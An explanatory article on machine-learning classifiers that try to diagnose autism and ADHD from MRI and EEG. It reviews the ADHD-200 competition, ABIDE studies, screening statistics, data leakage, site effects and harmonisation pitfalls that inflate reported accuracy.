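# AI diagnosis of autism and ADHD from MRI and EEG: accuracy, screening and clinical over-reliance

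## How autism and ADHD are diagnosed, and what a classifier adds

Autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are neurodevelopmental disorders, meaning that they begin during childhood development. Clinicians diagnose both from behaviour, and researchers have long hoped to add a measurement of the brain. They train classifiers on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans or on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A classifier is software that learns from labelled examples to assign a person to a group, usually with a probability. Published accuracies range from little better than guessing to above 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers tested the classifiers.

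### Diagnosis from behaviour

Most research uses the criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). According to a summary by the CDC, the US public health agency, an autism diagnosis requires persistent impairments in social interaction, as well as restricted, repetitive behaviour, interests or activities. An ADHD diagnosis requires lasting inattention, or hyperactivity and impulsiveness, or both. These signs must go back to childhood, appear in more than one setting, such as home and school, and interfere with daily life.

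To assess a child for autism, clinicians take a developmental history, observe the child's social communication and behaviour directly, consider other explanations, and work out what the child needs help with (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026, *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children aged 0–5*, drawing on clinical guidance). When a specialist team does the assessment, all its members must agree that the person meets the criteria, according to the National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026). An ADHD assessment relies on interviews and on rating scales that parents and teachers fill in.

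No laboratory test can establish whether someone has autism or ADHD. *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge*, a 2026 paper, points out that inattention, hyperactivity and autistic traits vary continuously across the population. A clinician therefore has to judge when they are severe and disabling enough to count as a disorder. A cut-off on a rating scale helps, but someone still has to interpret the score in light of the person's history and circumstances.

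### Prevalence and waiting times

In 2025 the CDC estimated that 1 in 31 US children had autism, up from 1 in 150 in 2000. The 2025 figure covers 8-year-olds in 16 communities in 2022, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Raises Autism Prevalence Estimate* (2025). It counts recorded diagnoses, so it rises when clinicians diagnose more readily as well as when more children are autistic. Surveys that assess people directly, whether or not anyone has referred them, show less change. In England they put autism at about 1 in 100 adults in 2007, 2014 and 2023–24, according to the interim report of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026). For ADHD, the same report cites estimates of about 5% of children and 2% to 3% of adults, with no sign of a dramatic rise over recent decades.

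Even so, demand for assessment has risen. The number of children and young people in England waiting for an ADHD assessment rose from about 21,000 in April 2019 to about 270,000 in December 2025. *UK ADHD crisis*, the consultancy Carnall Farrar's own analysis of health service data, puts the total at more than 560,000 when adults are included.

The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) reports 294,792 open referrals for autism assessment in England in June 2026, 15% more than a year before, with average waits as long as three years in some areas. The true number is probably higher, because one provider, the Owl Centre, did not submit its June data on time. NHS Digital's *Data quality* (2026) attributes the fall from 310,794 open referrals in May to this missing data. The Owl Centre had 22,900 open referrals in May. If that number had not changed, the June total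 would have been about 317,700. In March, NHS Digital found that 89.7% of open referrals had been open for at least 13 weeks, the longest wait that national guidance recommends.

An objective test is therefore appealing. In one observational study of English services that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, diagnosis took 375 days on average and used 11.5 hours of professional time per child. The share of people referred for an autism assessment who are then diagnosed also varies significantly across England. A scan takes less than an hour, and a computer would apply the same rule to everyone.

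### Where services lose children

A faster or more accurate test would shorten only the part of the delay that comes from detection. Toddlers are usually screened with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (M-CHAT), a short questionnaire for parents. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that in routine care, across a network of 25,999 US toddlers, the checklist flagged only 38.8% of the children who later received an autism diagnosis. Of the children it flagged, 14.6% turned out to be autistic. The figures were similar in a second group of 36,233 toddlers, at 33.1% and 17.8%, though clinicians there often skipped the follow-up interview that is part of the method. Repeated checks find more autistic children. An Australian programme in which health workers observed children between 12 and 24 months caught 61.5% of autistic children, and an estimated 96.1% once it added a check at 42 months.

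Many children don't get the recommended referrals after a positive screen. In one US study, 18% of the children who failed a screen later received an autism diagnosis and 59% received another neurodevelopmental diagnosis, but clinicians referred only 31% of the group for specialist evaluation. In another, 40.2% of flagged children got at least one of the recommended referrals and 3.7% got all of them. A large US research network found an average gap of 26.9 months between a child's first developmental screening and an autism diagnosis.

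Some of the reasons are not medical. *Staff perspectives on a novel pediatric developmental screening and referral program* describes a US health centre that referred 1,274 children in two years and followed up 74% of them within 30 days. Staff said that some families declined because of stigma, fear of immigration or children's services, or the need to find housing first. A brain scan would not have changed any of that, and would have added another positive result for the same overstretched services to act on.

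### The dispute over the autism label

Researchers who train a classifier on autism also need the diagnosis to mean roughly the same thing across clinics and decades. Uta Frith, a psychologist at University College London who began studying autism in 1966, argues that the label has widened until it covers people with little in common. She traces the widening through successive editions of the diagnostic manual in *Autism spectrum disorder* (Frith, 2026). The 1994 edition added Asperger disorder, for people with good language and no intellectual disability. The current edition combines the separate diagnoses into a single spectrum and counts symptoms that a person masks or had only in the past.

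Frith argues for splitting the autism spectrum into at least two groups, mostly on the basis of population figures. The earliest survey, of children in the English county of Middlesex, found 4 autistic children in 10,000; recent UK school data suggest 1 in 57. In Sweden, the share of autism cases with intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. Boys there outnumber girls by about three to one among people diagnosed before 15, but the numbers are close to equal among those diagnosed later. Frith argues that if services were merely catching up with girls they used to miss, more girls would by now be getting early diagnoses, and they are not. Genetic studies also link later-diagnosed autism more closely to ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

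The National Autistic Society replied on the day of publication that diagnoses have risen because people understand autism better, and that proposed subtypes "have no clinical value". It fears that people would lose support if the label were split. Andrew Hugill, an autistic professor, says Frith's view is simply wrong. He had responded to an earlier interview with Frith in *The autism spectrum has not collapsed*.

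*Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, a study of the UK and Sweden, notes that in surveys autistic features seem no more common in the population than before, which is consistent with both overdue recognition and a lower threshold for diagnosis. Frith's contrast between early and late diagnosis gives some support to the idea that autism is more than one condition, but some of that contrast would appear even if it were one, since parents and doctors notice a child who does not speak sooner than one who does. Under either view, the autistic people in a scan collection from 2005 may differ a good deal from those a clinic sees now, which is a problem for anyone building a classifier.

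### From a recording to a probability

A nine-year-old whose school suspects ADHD could be given a structural MRI scan, which takes a few minutes and produces a three-dimensional image of the brain made up of cubes about a millimetre across. Software marks out the brain's regions and measures them, for instance the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) or the volume of a deeper structure. These measurements, called features, are the classifier's input.

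Resting-state functional MRI tracks blood-oxygen changes in the brain while the child lies still without doing a task. A scanner that takes one image of the whole brain every two seconds for six minutes yields 180 images. Software lines them up to correct for head movement, fits them to a standard brain and averages the signal within each of, say, 200 regions, which gives each region a series of 180 values. Researchers then compute the functional connectivity of every pair of regions, or how closely their signals rise and fall together, usually as a correlation between −1 and 1. Two hundred regions make 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs, so each child's scan provides 19,900 features.

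For an EEG, the child wears a cap of electrodes, often 19, each measuring voltage a few hundred times a second. A technician or a program removes stretches spoiled by blinks and muscle movement, cuts the rest into segments of a few seconds and calculates how much of the signal falls into each frequency band. Theta waves, for example, cycle roughly four to eight times a second and beta waves roughly 13 to 30. Measuring five bands at 19 electrodes gives 95 features per segment. EEG is cheaper than MRI and easier to do with a restless child, but it locates brain activity much less precisely.

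The classifier then turns features into a probability. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, it multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training means finding the weights that best reproduce known diagnoses. Neural networks stack many layers of such sums but learn from labelled examples in the same way. With 19,900 features and a few hundred people, many sets of weights will fit the training data by chance. The weights can also reflect something other than the condition. Children with ADHD tend to move more in the scanner, and movement distorts the correlations, so a classifier may partly be detecting fidgeting, which a teacher could report without a scan.

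### How researchers score a classifier

Somebody chooses a cut-off to turn the probability into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the test ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can badly mislead when a condition is uncommon. If 1 child in 31 is autistic, a program that calls nobody autistic is right 97% of the time.

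Families usually want to know something else, namely how likely it is that a flagged child has the condition. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a health service gives it to 10,000 children, of whom 1 in 31 is autistic. It flags 290 of the 323 autistic children and 968 of the 9,677 others. Only 23% of the flagged children are autistic, a percentage called the test's positive predictive value. In a clinic where half the children are autistic, the same test has a positive predictive value of 90%.

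The likelihood ratio gives the same information as a multiplier on the odds. For a positive result it is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. For a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here about 0.11. A child whose odds of having the condition are 1 to 30 before the test has odds of 9 to 30 after a positive result, which is again a probability of 23%.

All these figures depend on whom the researchers tested. In cross-validation, they repeatedly train the classifier on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, for example on each tenth of the people in turn. External validation is a harder test because it uses people from a source that played no part in building the classifier. Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training and inflates its score, as when segments of one child's EEG appear in both the training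 and test sets. A site effect is a difference in the data caused by the scanner, procedure or recruitment at one centre rather than by the condition. If one hospital supplied most of the autistic volunteers, a classifier can score well by recognising that hospital's scanner, and cross-validation within the same dataset may not reveal this.

There is far less research on related conditions such as dyslexia and tic disorders, and much of it consists of single studies with a few dozen people per group. Groups that small leave a wide margin of error. If a classifier is right about 56 of 80 people (70%), its accuracy on similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. Such results provide little evidence of how a test would perform in a clinic. Of these conditions, only autism and ADHD have enough shared data to study the question properly.

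### The limit set by the labels

Even a flawless external validation measures only a classifier's agreement with a reference standard, the diagnosis against which researchers score it. For autism and ADHD, that standard is the judgement of a clinician or clinical team. If a clinic misdiagnoses 10 of every 100 children, a classifier that always detects the true condition will disagree with the clinic on those 10 and score 90%. A less accurate classifier that reproduces the clinic's diagnoses, mistakes included, will score 100%.

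A classifier trained on clinicians' diagnoses might be more accurate than those diagnoses if the clinicians' mistakes are random, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of cases. But testing the classifier against the same clinicians' diagnoses can't show whether it is. The mistakes are also unlikely to be all random. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that the current category leads clinicians both to diagnose autism wrongly and to miss it, especially where services don't assess adults thoroughly enough. A classifier trained on diagnoses from a clinic that tends to overlook autistic women will tend to overlook them too.

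To show that a classifier beats clinicians, researchers would need to judge both against something other than clinicians' usual diagnoses. They could follow children for years to see which diagnosis still fit, have a panel with far more information re-diagnose the disputed cases, or test whether people do better when the classifier guides their care. All of these are slower and more expensive than testing a classifier on existing scans.

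### Four uses

How accurate a classifier must be depends on its use. Screening every child requires the most accuracy, because few of those tested have the condition and there are many false alarms, as the 23% above shows. MRI is also expensive, and it is hard to keep a toddler still during a scan. Even for questionnaires, which cost almost nothing, the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening children when nobody has raised a concern about them.

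Sorting a waiting list is a more forgiving use of a classifier, because everyone on the list has a referral, so the condition is far more common, and a mistake delays an assessment without denying it. The AUC is a natural measure because the task is to rank people. However, a classifier estimates how likely a diagnosis is, while NHS England's *ADHD service delivery and prioritisation* advises services to build a waiting list based on need, with clinicians reviewing it. A child who almost certainly has ADHD but is coping at school may need help less urgently than one whose diagnosis is doubtful and who has stopped attending.

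The value of a classifier as a diagnostic aid depends on how much its result adds to the history and observation the clinician already has. A result with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a clinician's estimate of the probability of a diagnosis from 50% to 90%, but only if it carries information the clinician has not already counted. Researchers therefore need to compare clinicians with and without the software on children who are hard to diagnose, such as those with a language disorder or severe anxiety. Many studies instead compare diagnosed children with children who have no difficulties, which is an easier task than clinics face. Clinicians may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

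In principle, the strongest case for using a brain measure is to predict autism before symptoms appear, because a six-month-old shows little behaviour from which to diagnose it. Researchers scan the infant, wait about two years and compare the software's prediction with a clinician's diagnosis. The reference standard is still a clinician's judgement, but accurate predictions would show that the software can detect signs of autism earlier than any clinician could. They would not show that families benefit from knowing earlier. A recent meta-analysis that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite found, on evidence of low to moderate certainty, that very early interventions do not bring uniformly large or consistent improvements by the age of three.

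## The ADHD-200 competition, where a model without brain scans scored highest

Before 2011, researchers who tried to diagnose psychiatric conditions from functional MRI usually worked with a few dozen people. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) lists twelve such studies, with a median of 39 participants and a median accuracy of 86%. Two were on ADHD, and both used the same 9 patients and 11 controls (people without the condition). The ADHD-200 competition was the first chance to test whether similar accuracy was possible among nearly a thousand people.

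The ADHD-200 Consortium, a group of research centres on three continents, pooled scans its members had already collected at eight sites. According to its own report, *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012), it released data in March 2011 on 776 people aged 7 to 21, of whom 285 had ADHD and 491 were controls. Each file contained a resting-state fMRI scan, a structural scan, the diagnosis, age, sex, handedness and, in most cases, IQ scores. In July the organisers released 197 more files without the diagnoses, which competing teams had to predict.

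Teams classified each person as a control, as having ADHD of the inattentive type, or as having ADHD of the combined type, which involves hyperactivity and impulsiveness as well as inattention. The organisers left out the mainly hyperactive type because only 11 people in the collection had it. A correct answer earned one point, and identifying ADHD but choosing the wrong type earned half a point, for a maximum score of 195. Fifty teams said they would compete, and 21 sent in predictions.

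The organisers withheld the test participants' diagnoses, so no team could adjust its classifier to suit them. This kind of test, called a held-out test, is stricter than cross-validation but easier than full external validation, since most of the test participants came from the same sites as the training data. Among the teams that used scans, accuracy averaged 54.1% for people from those sites and 40.2% for people from new sites.

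### An entry without brain scans

A team from the University of Alberta got the highest score, 124 points, and the highest accuracy, 62.52%. Its classifier, a logistic regression, used only site, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores.

The team tried many ways of classifying the scans and ran the personal data alone only as a comparison. It then submitted the method that did best in cross-validation, which was the personal data alone. Yarkoni's (2011) blog post *more on the ADHD-200 competition results* quotes the team's project manager, Matthew Brown, who found it "very frustrating" that no scan-based method did better.

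The organisers named Johns Hopkins University the winner, with 119 points and an accuracy of 60.51%. The official announcement, the Child Mind Institute's *Johns Hopkins Team Wins ‘ADHD-200 Global Competition’* (2011), credits Hopkins with the most points "of the eligible competitors". Alberta was ineligible because the organisers wanted predictions based on the brain. In a guest post, *SMART thoughts on the ADHD 200 Data Analysis Competition* (2011), Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues from the winning team sympathised with the organisers' aim of getting many people to sift through noisy scans. But they thought the rule about what counted as using the scans was too vague to justify eliminating anyone.

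The Hopkins entry was a majority vote of four classifiers, each of which also took age, sex, IQ, handedness and site as inputs alongside the scans, according to *Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging* (Eloyan, Muschelli and colleagues, 2012). Of the top two entries, then, one used only personal data and the other added scans, which brought no visible advantage.

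However, the gap between the two was only two percentage points of accuracy, or about four people out of 195, which could easily be luck. Caffo and colleagues point out that the team in fifth or tenth place may have had the most informative method.

### How site, sex and IQ gave the diagnosis away

Early accounts of the Alberta entry, including the organisers', list age, sex, handedness and IQ but not site, which mattered a great deal because the centres had recruited very different mixes of people. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Brown and colleagues report. They exclude 108 training participants with scans of doubtful quality and 26 test participants from Brown University, whose diagnoses the organisers did not release.

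| Site | ADHD in training set | ADHD in test set |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 78 of 194 (40%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |
| New York University | 97 of 188 (52%) | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Kennedy Krieger Institute | 20 of 78 (26%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| University of Pittsburgh | 0 of 66 (0%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Oregon Health and Science University | 28 of 64 (44%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| Washington University in St. Louis | 0 of 40 (0%) | no participants |
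| NeuroIMAGE (Netherlands) | 16 of 38 (42%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| All | 239 of 668 (36%) | 77 of 171 (45%) |

Pittsburgh and Washington University supplied only controls to the training set, so a model could identify 106 of the 429 controls, about a quarter, from site alone without error. This raised cross-validation scores but helped little on the test set, where Washington University had no participants and four of the nine people from Pittsburgh had ADHD.

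New York was a more useful clue. A program that answered "ADHD" for everyone from the New York site and "control" for everyone else would be right about 111 of the 171 test participants, or 65%, on the simpler task of telling ADHD from no ADHD. Brown and colleagues' classifiers, which used all the personal data, got 65.5% and 69.0%. Some of the program's accuracy would be luck, because people with ADHD only narrowly outnumbered controls in New York's training data.

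Sex and IQ also helped predict diagnosis. Boys made up 82% of the combined-type group and 74% of the inattentive group, but 52% of controls. Average full-scale IQ was 114 among controls, 108 in the combined group and 104 in the inattentive group. A classifier can also combine such clues. Jesse Brown, whose UCLA and Yale team came fourth, wrote in a comment on Yarkoni's blog that girls with high IQs from the Oregon site were very likely to be controls. The team had considered using personal data alone, which Brown thought "preposterous" at the time.

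Some of this is legitimate evidence, since clinicians diagnose ADHD more often in boys and any clinic knows a child's sex. Site is not, because it reflects whom each centre chose to recruit and carries no information about the child. In their report, the organisers argued that sex and IQ would not be enough in practice, where a clinician must choose among many conditions. That is true, but the models that used scans were tested on the same simplified choice, and the clinician's task would be harder for them too.

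### Guessing "control" every time

The organisers put the accuracy of random guessing at between 33% and 38.75%, and by that standard all but one team did better than chance. But controls were the largest group, so labelling everyone a control is much more accurate than guessing at random. It would be correct for 64.2% of the 668 people in Brown and colleagues' training set and 55.0% of the 171 in their test set.

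A commenter on Yarkoni's blog calculated that answering "control" for everyone would have earned about 107 points, a higher score than half the teams got. The teams' average accuracy, 49.8%, was below this baseline, and the fourth-placed team's 54.87% matched it. Alberta beat the baseline by about seven percentage points and Hopkins by about five.

The scoring also favored answering "control". Caffo and colleagues explain that a team could earn a full point for each control by giving that answer, whereas an answer of ADHD might earn only half a point even when the person had it. The Hopkins entry had a specificity of 94%, which the Child Mind Institute called "a fantastic result", but a program that labels everyone a control has a specificity of 100%. The entry's sensitivity was 21%, so it missed about four in five people with ADHD.

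The likelihood ratios show that a clinician would learn little from it. The ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.06 = 3.5 for a positive result and 0.79 ÷ 0.94 = 0.84 for a negative one. If a child had a 50% chance of having ADHD before the test, a positive result would raise it to 78%, but a negative result, which is far more common, would only lower it to 46%.

### Whether the scans added anything

In a comment on Yarkoni's first post about the result, *brain-based prediction of ADHD* (2011), Sanjay Srivastava said that the key issue is "incremental validity", or how much a measurement improves a prediction beyond what cheaper information already provides. Researchers can test this by training one classifier on personal data and another on personal data plus scans, then comparing them on the same held-out people. Srivastava also wanted to see scans compared with a clinician's ordinary assessment, the comparison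 that would matter most to a clinic.

Even if a classifier that uses only scans does well, that doesn't show it is detecting ADHD. The neuroscientist Russ Poldrack pointed out that it might instead be picking up the effects of age, sex or IQ on the brain. It might also be picking up head movement. Eloyan and colleagues suspected that the brain features in one of their best classifiers mostly reflected how people moved in the scanner.

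In their own comparison, adding scans raised one classifier's score on people held out of the training data from 71% to 75%, and another's from 73% to 78%. But the first classifier's sensitivity fell from 44% to 35% while its specificity rose from 89% to 97%, and the second's sensitivity fell from 69% to 53% while its specificity rose from 71% to 84%. The sum of sensitivity and specificity fell slightly each time. With scans, the classifiers labelled more people as controls, which the scoring favoured, and these figures do not show that they got better at telling the groups apart.

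Brown and colleagues found no benefit from scans either. Their best scan-based classifier reached 70.7% in cross-validation on the two-way task, against 75.0% for one using personal data. Each processed fMRI scan contained about 70 million numbers, which the researchers reduced to 200 features per person. Even then, some classifiers learned patterns that happened to fit the training participants, so they got every diagnosis right in that group but did no better than the "control" baseline on new people.

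The best evidence in favour of scans comes from the team that finished fifth. Bohland, Saperstein and colleagues (2012) continued their work after the competition and, in *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, tested their classifiers on 168 of the held-out participants. A classifier using personal data and site had an AUC of 0.72, and adding structural and functional scans raised it to 0.78. Sex and site can't easily explain the gain, because the simpler classifier already used both, but head movement might. With 168 people, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.78 is roughly 0.07 either way, so the result is promising but needs repeating on a new group.

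Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2012), in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, examined another source of inflated scores, the data leakage that occurs if recordings of the same child end up in both the training and test sets. Some of the 923 participants had several fMRI recordings, and treating each recording as a separate example gave 1,339 examples. When they corrected for this leakage and for differences between sites, accuracy dropped so far that they had to revise most of the conclusions from their standard analysis.

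### Why a real brain difference can be a poor test

Caffo and colleagues were sceptical of MRI as a diagnostic tool, but objected when people concluded from the result that MRI was of doubtful value for studying ADHD. They gave the example of a drug trial in which 8 of 50 people on the drug lose their ADHD symptoms, compared with 1 of 50 on a placebo. The drug probably works, but the best prediction for any one person is still that the symptoms will continue, with or without the drug. Knowing who took it therefore barely improves accuracy.

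Brown and colleagues illustrate the same point with simulated brain measurements from two groups of 1,000 people. The group averages differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, but using the measurement to assign individuals to a group is right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A large sample makes it possible to detect a small average difference, but doesn't reduce the overlap between the groups.

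The measured brain differences in ADHD are small. The largest collection of ADHD scans belongs to ENIGMA, an international project that has combined data on more than 4,100 people with and without ADHD from 37 sites. *Machine learning and MRI-based diagnostic models for ADHD*, a 2020 review that Zhang-James, Razavi and colleagues updated in 2022, reports that several brain regions are smaller on average in children with ADHD, by 0.11 to 0.19 standard deviations. ENIGMA found no significant differences in adolescents or adults. If two groups of equal size differ by 0.19 standard deviations on a normally distributed measure, the best possible cut-off classifies about 54% of people correctly. A classifier can do better by combining many measures that carry different information, which is the main reason to keep trying to diagnose ADHD from scans.

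### Accuracy since the competition

One reply to the 2011 result is that methods have since improved and samples have grown. Zhang-James and colleagues reviewed 55 studies published up to July 2022 and found partial support for this. Accuracy on held-out participants had risen over the years, but it was not related to the size of the training sample. In calculating the overall trend, they left out an outlier, a 2021 study also led by Zhang-James that had the largest sample and a low accuracy. All but one of the 23 studies with a held-out test used the ADHD-200 data. Most of the test diagnoses have been public since the competition, so researchers can try many methods on the same people and publish whichever works best.

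Of the 55 studies, 31 reported only cross-validation, and their accuracies were higher on average than those from held-out tests. The competition entries show the same pattern. The four classifiers in the Hopkins entry scored between 72% and 78% in the team's internal checks, but the combined entry scored 61% in the competition. Part of that drop may reflect the smaller share of controls in the test set, which meant that the answer "control" was correct less often. But the AUC does not depend on the share of controls, and Bohland and colleagues' AUC for personal data still fell from 0.81 in cross-validation to 0.72 in the test.

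Even the higher held-out accuracies should be compared with a simple baseline. *Transforming 3D MRI to 2D Feature Maps Using Pre-Trained Models*, a more recent study of the same dataset, reports that a neural network called DeepFMRI reached 73.1% accuracy on the New York part, with a sensitivity of 65.5% and a specificity of 91.6%. These percentages match correct answers for 19 of the 29 New York test participants with ADHD and 11 of the 12 controls, or 30 of 41 overall. Answering "ADHD" for all 41 would have been right 29 times. DeepFMRI did separate the two groups, which a constant answer cannot do, but 12 controls are far too few to establish its specificity.

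*Artificial intelligence for children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies that used MRI and other kinds of data, and 34 of them still relied on cross-validation. The highest accuracy was 98.23%. Some samples are also still small. *Gray matter volume alterations in adolescents with ADHD* used 27 adolescents with ADHD and 34 controls. The researchers selected features separately within each round of cross-validation, but the features came from brain regions that they had already found to differ between the two groups. If they used all 61 participants to find those regions, information about the test cases leaked into the classifier before cross-validation began.

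Large cohorts that recruit from the general population could avoid some of these problems. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study follows a large, varied group of US children and scans them at many sites with matched procedures. *Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* used ABCD data to classify autism, with modest results. These results are only indirect evidence about ADHD. The paper also relied on parents' reports of a diagnosis and had no outside group on which to test the classifier.

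An expert task force on ADHD has proposed that a useful biological test should have at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, confirmed by two independent studies. Zhang-James and colleagues concluded that MRI research had not yet produced a clinically useful classifier, and the more recent studies do not overturn that conclusion. The competition's organisers never expected MRI to become a first-line test, partly because of its cost. They thought it might eventually help with complex cases, such as when a clinician is unsure which of several conditions a child has.

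Some researchers have begun working on that harder task. *ADBrainNet*, a neural network that classifies resting-state scans as autism, control or one of three types of ADHD, was right 61.87% of the time. Site effects could be an even bigger problem here, because if the autism scans come from one collection and the ADHD scans from another, a classifier may use differences between the scanners to tell the conditions apart.

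## Autism classifiers trained on the ABIDE scans

Most work on autism classifiers uses the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a shared scan collection much like ADHD-200. It pools scans that research groups had already made for their own studies. Its first release, ABIDE I, covers 1,112 people (539 autistic people and 573 controls) from 17 sites, according to Chen (2025) in *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*. Some sites supplied more than one batch of scans, so many papers count 20 sites.

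The ABIDE sites used different scanners and recruitment methods. *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation* (Fuentes and Patterson, 2026) describes the 860 people whose resting-state scans passed its quality checks. Their average age was 17, and 16% were female. The largest site had 172 people and the smallest had 8. Some scans contained 78 images of the brain and others 296. The controls are typically developing volunteers, so distinguishing them from autistic people is easier than the task clinics face.

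### From scan to prediction

Most ABIDE classifiers use functional connectivity, the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions. The number of correlations per person depends on the atlas, the map that researchers use to divide the brain into regions. An atlas with 116 regions gives 6,670, while one with 39 regions gives 741.

The simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, treat these correlations as one long list of numbers, as does a support vector machine. A support vector machine looks for the boundary, straight or curved, that separates the two groups with the widest possible gap.

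A graph network also takes into account which regions each correlation connects. Researchers usually keep only the strongest correlations, perhaps the top 15% or 20%, as links between regions. Each layer then updates a region's numbers by mixing in those of the regions linked to it. After a few layers, the network averages over all regions and turns the result into a probability of autism. A graph attention network also learns how much weight to give each link. Some researchers instead build a population graph, in which each point is a person and links join people of similar age or the same sex or site.

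### 95% and 58% in the same paper

Graph networks have produced some of the highest and some of the lowest accuracies on ABIDE. *Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports both, from two separate analyses of ABIDE I.

| | Smaller analysis | Larger analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 autistic, 200 controls | 505 autistic, 530 controls |
| Processing of scans | The researchers' own, with the FSL software | Ready-processed scans from a public project |
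| Brain regions | 116 or 39 | 111 |
| Test | One split: 280 people for training, 60 for validation, 60 for testing | Five-fold cross-validation |
| Correction for site | None specified | ComBat, with diagnosis among its inputs |
| Accuracy of graph networks | 73.3%, 84.0% and 95.0% | 58.26% |
| Accuracy of other classifiers | None tested | 68.79% to 69.37% |

The 95.0% figure came from averaging the probabilities of five graph attention networks. In the larger analysis, a different graph network, BrainGAT, reached 58.26% accuracy, while a plain support vector machine reached 69.37%. Labeling everyone a control would have been correct 51.21% of the time.

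The classifiers in the larger analysis can be compared fairly directly because they were all applied to the same 1,035 people. BrainGAT misclassified about 115 more of them than the support vector machine did. One likely reason is that BrainGAT kept only the strongest 15% of correlations, about 916 of 6,105, and the weaker ones may contain useful information. A more complex network can also fit chance patterns in the training data more easily, and a thousand people is a small sample for this kind of model.

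The gap between the two analyses is much harder to interpret because they differ in nearly every way. Madani and colleagues do not report how many people came from each site in the smaller analysis, or the ages and sexes of each diagnostic group, so nobody can check whether the autistic people and controls were well matched. Their split of the 400 people allowed the same sites to appear in both training and testing, so a classifier could benefit from having trained on scans from the test participants' scanners.

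The smaller analysis doesn't show which change improved accuracy either. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.0% when the researchers switched from 116 brain regions to 39, but they also added a layer to the network and changed how it scales its numbers. The 84.0% must come from some calculation other than the test the paper describes, because with 60 test participants, 50 correct answers make 83.3% and 51 make 85.0%.

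The five-network version added attention, averaging and artificial training examples together. The researchers made five copies of each of the 280 training participants' correlations and added a little random noise to each copy, bringing the total to 1,680 examples. The copies can make a network less sensitive to noise, but they don't add data from new people.

### How much luck could explain

An accuracy of 95.0% on 60 people means 57 correct answers. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For a proportion p among n people, with z = 1.96, Madani and colleagues use this formula:

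limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the limits are 86.3% and 98.3%. One more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 93.3%.

The interval is wide, but even its lower end is well above 69%. If the five networks were really right 69.37% of the time, the probability of their classifying at least 57 of 60 people correctly would be about one in a million. So chance in who ended up in the test group cannot by itself explain the difference.

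The calculation assumes, however, that the researchers chose a classifier before seeing the test results. Madani and colleagues acknowledge that test results may have guided which saved version of the networks they kept. If so, they used results from the 60 people to help choose the classifier as well as to score it. The easier split and the selection of 400 people may also have contributed, and the paper gives no way to separate these effects.

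Reporting the best of several runs also inflates accuracy. *Graph Attention Network-Based Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) reports a maximum accuracy of 96.59% on ABIDE I, from a run with three mistakes among 88 people. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90%, its score on groups of 88 people would typically vary by about three percentage points either way, and the best of ten such scores would be around 95%.

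### When the correction uses the diagnosis

Researchers often try to remove site effects before training, a step called harmonisation. For each correlation, the ComBat method used in the larger analysis estimates how far a site's values lie above or below those of other sites and how widely they spread. It then shifts and rescales the values so that the sites match.

Done crudely, this could erase real differences. If one site recruited mostly autistic people, its average would partly reflect autism. Researchers therefore often give ComBat each person's diagnosis, so that it can estimate the difference between the groups and preserve it. Leaving out other inputs such as age, the correction works like this:

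corrected value = E + (measured value − E − site shift) ÷ site spread

Here E is the value ComBat expects for someone with that person's diagnosis. If values at one site spread twice as widely as elsewhere, ComBat halves each person's distance from E. This moves autistic people's values towards the autistic average and controls' values towards the control average. The two averages always differ slightly, if only by chance, so across 6,105 correlations these small shifts could together give a classifier strong evidence of each person's diagnosis.

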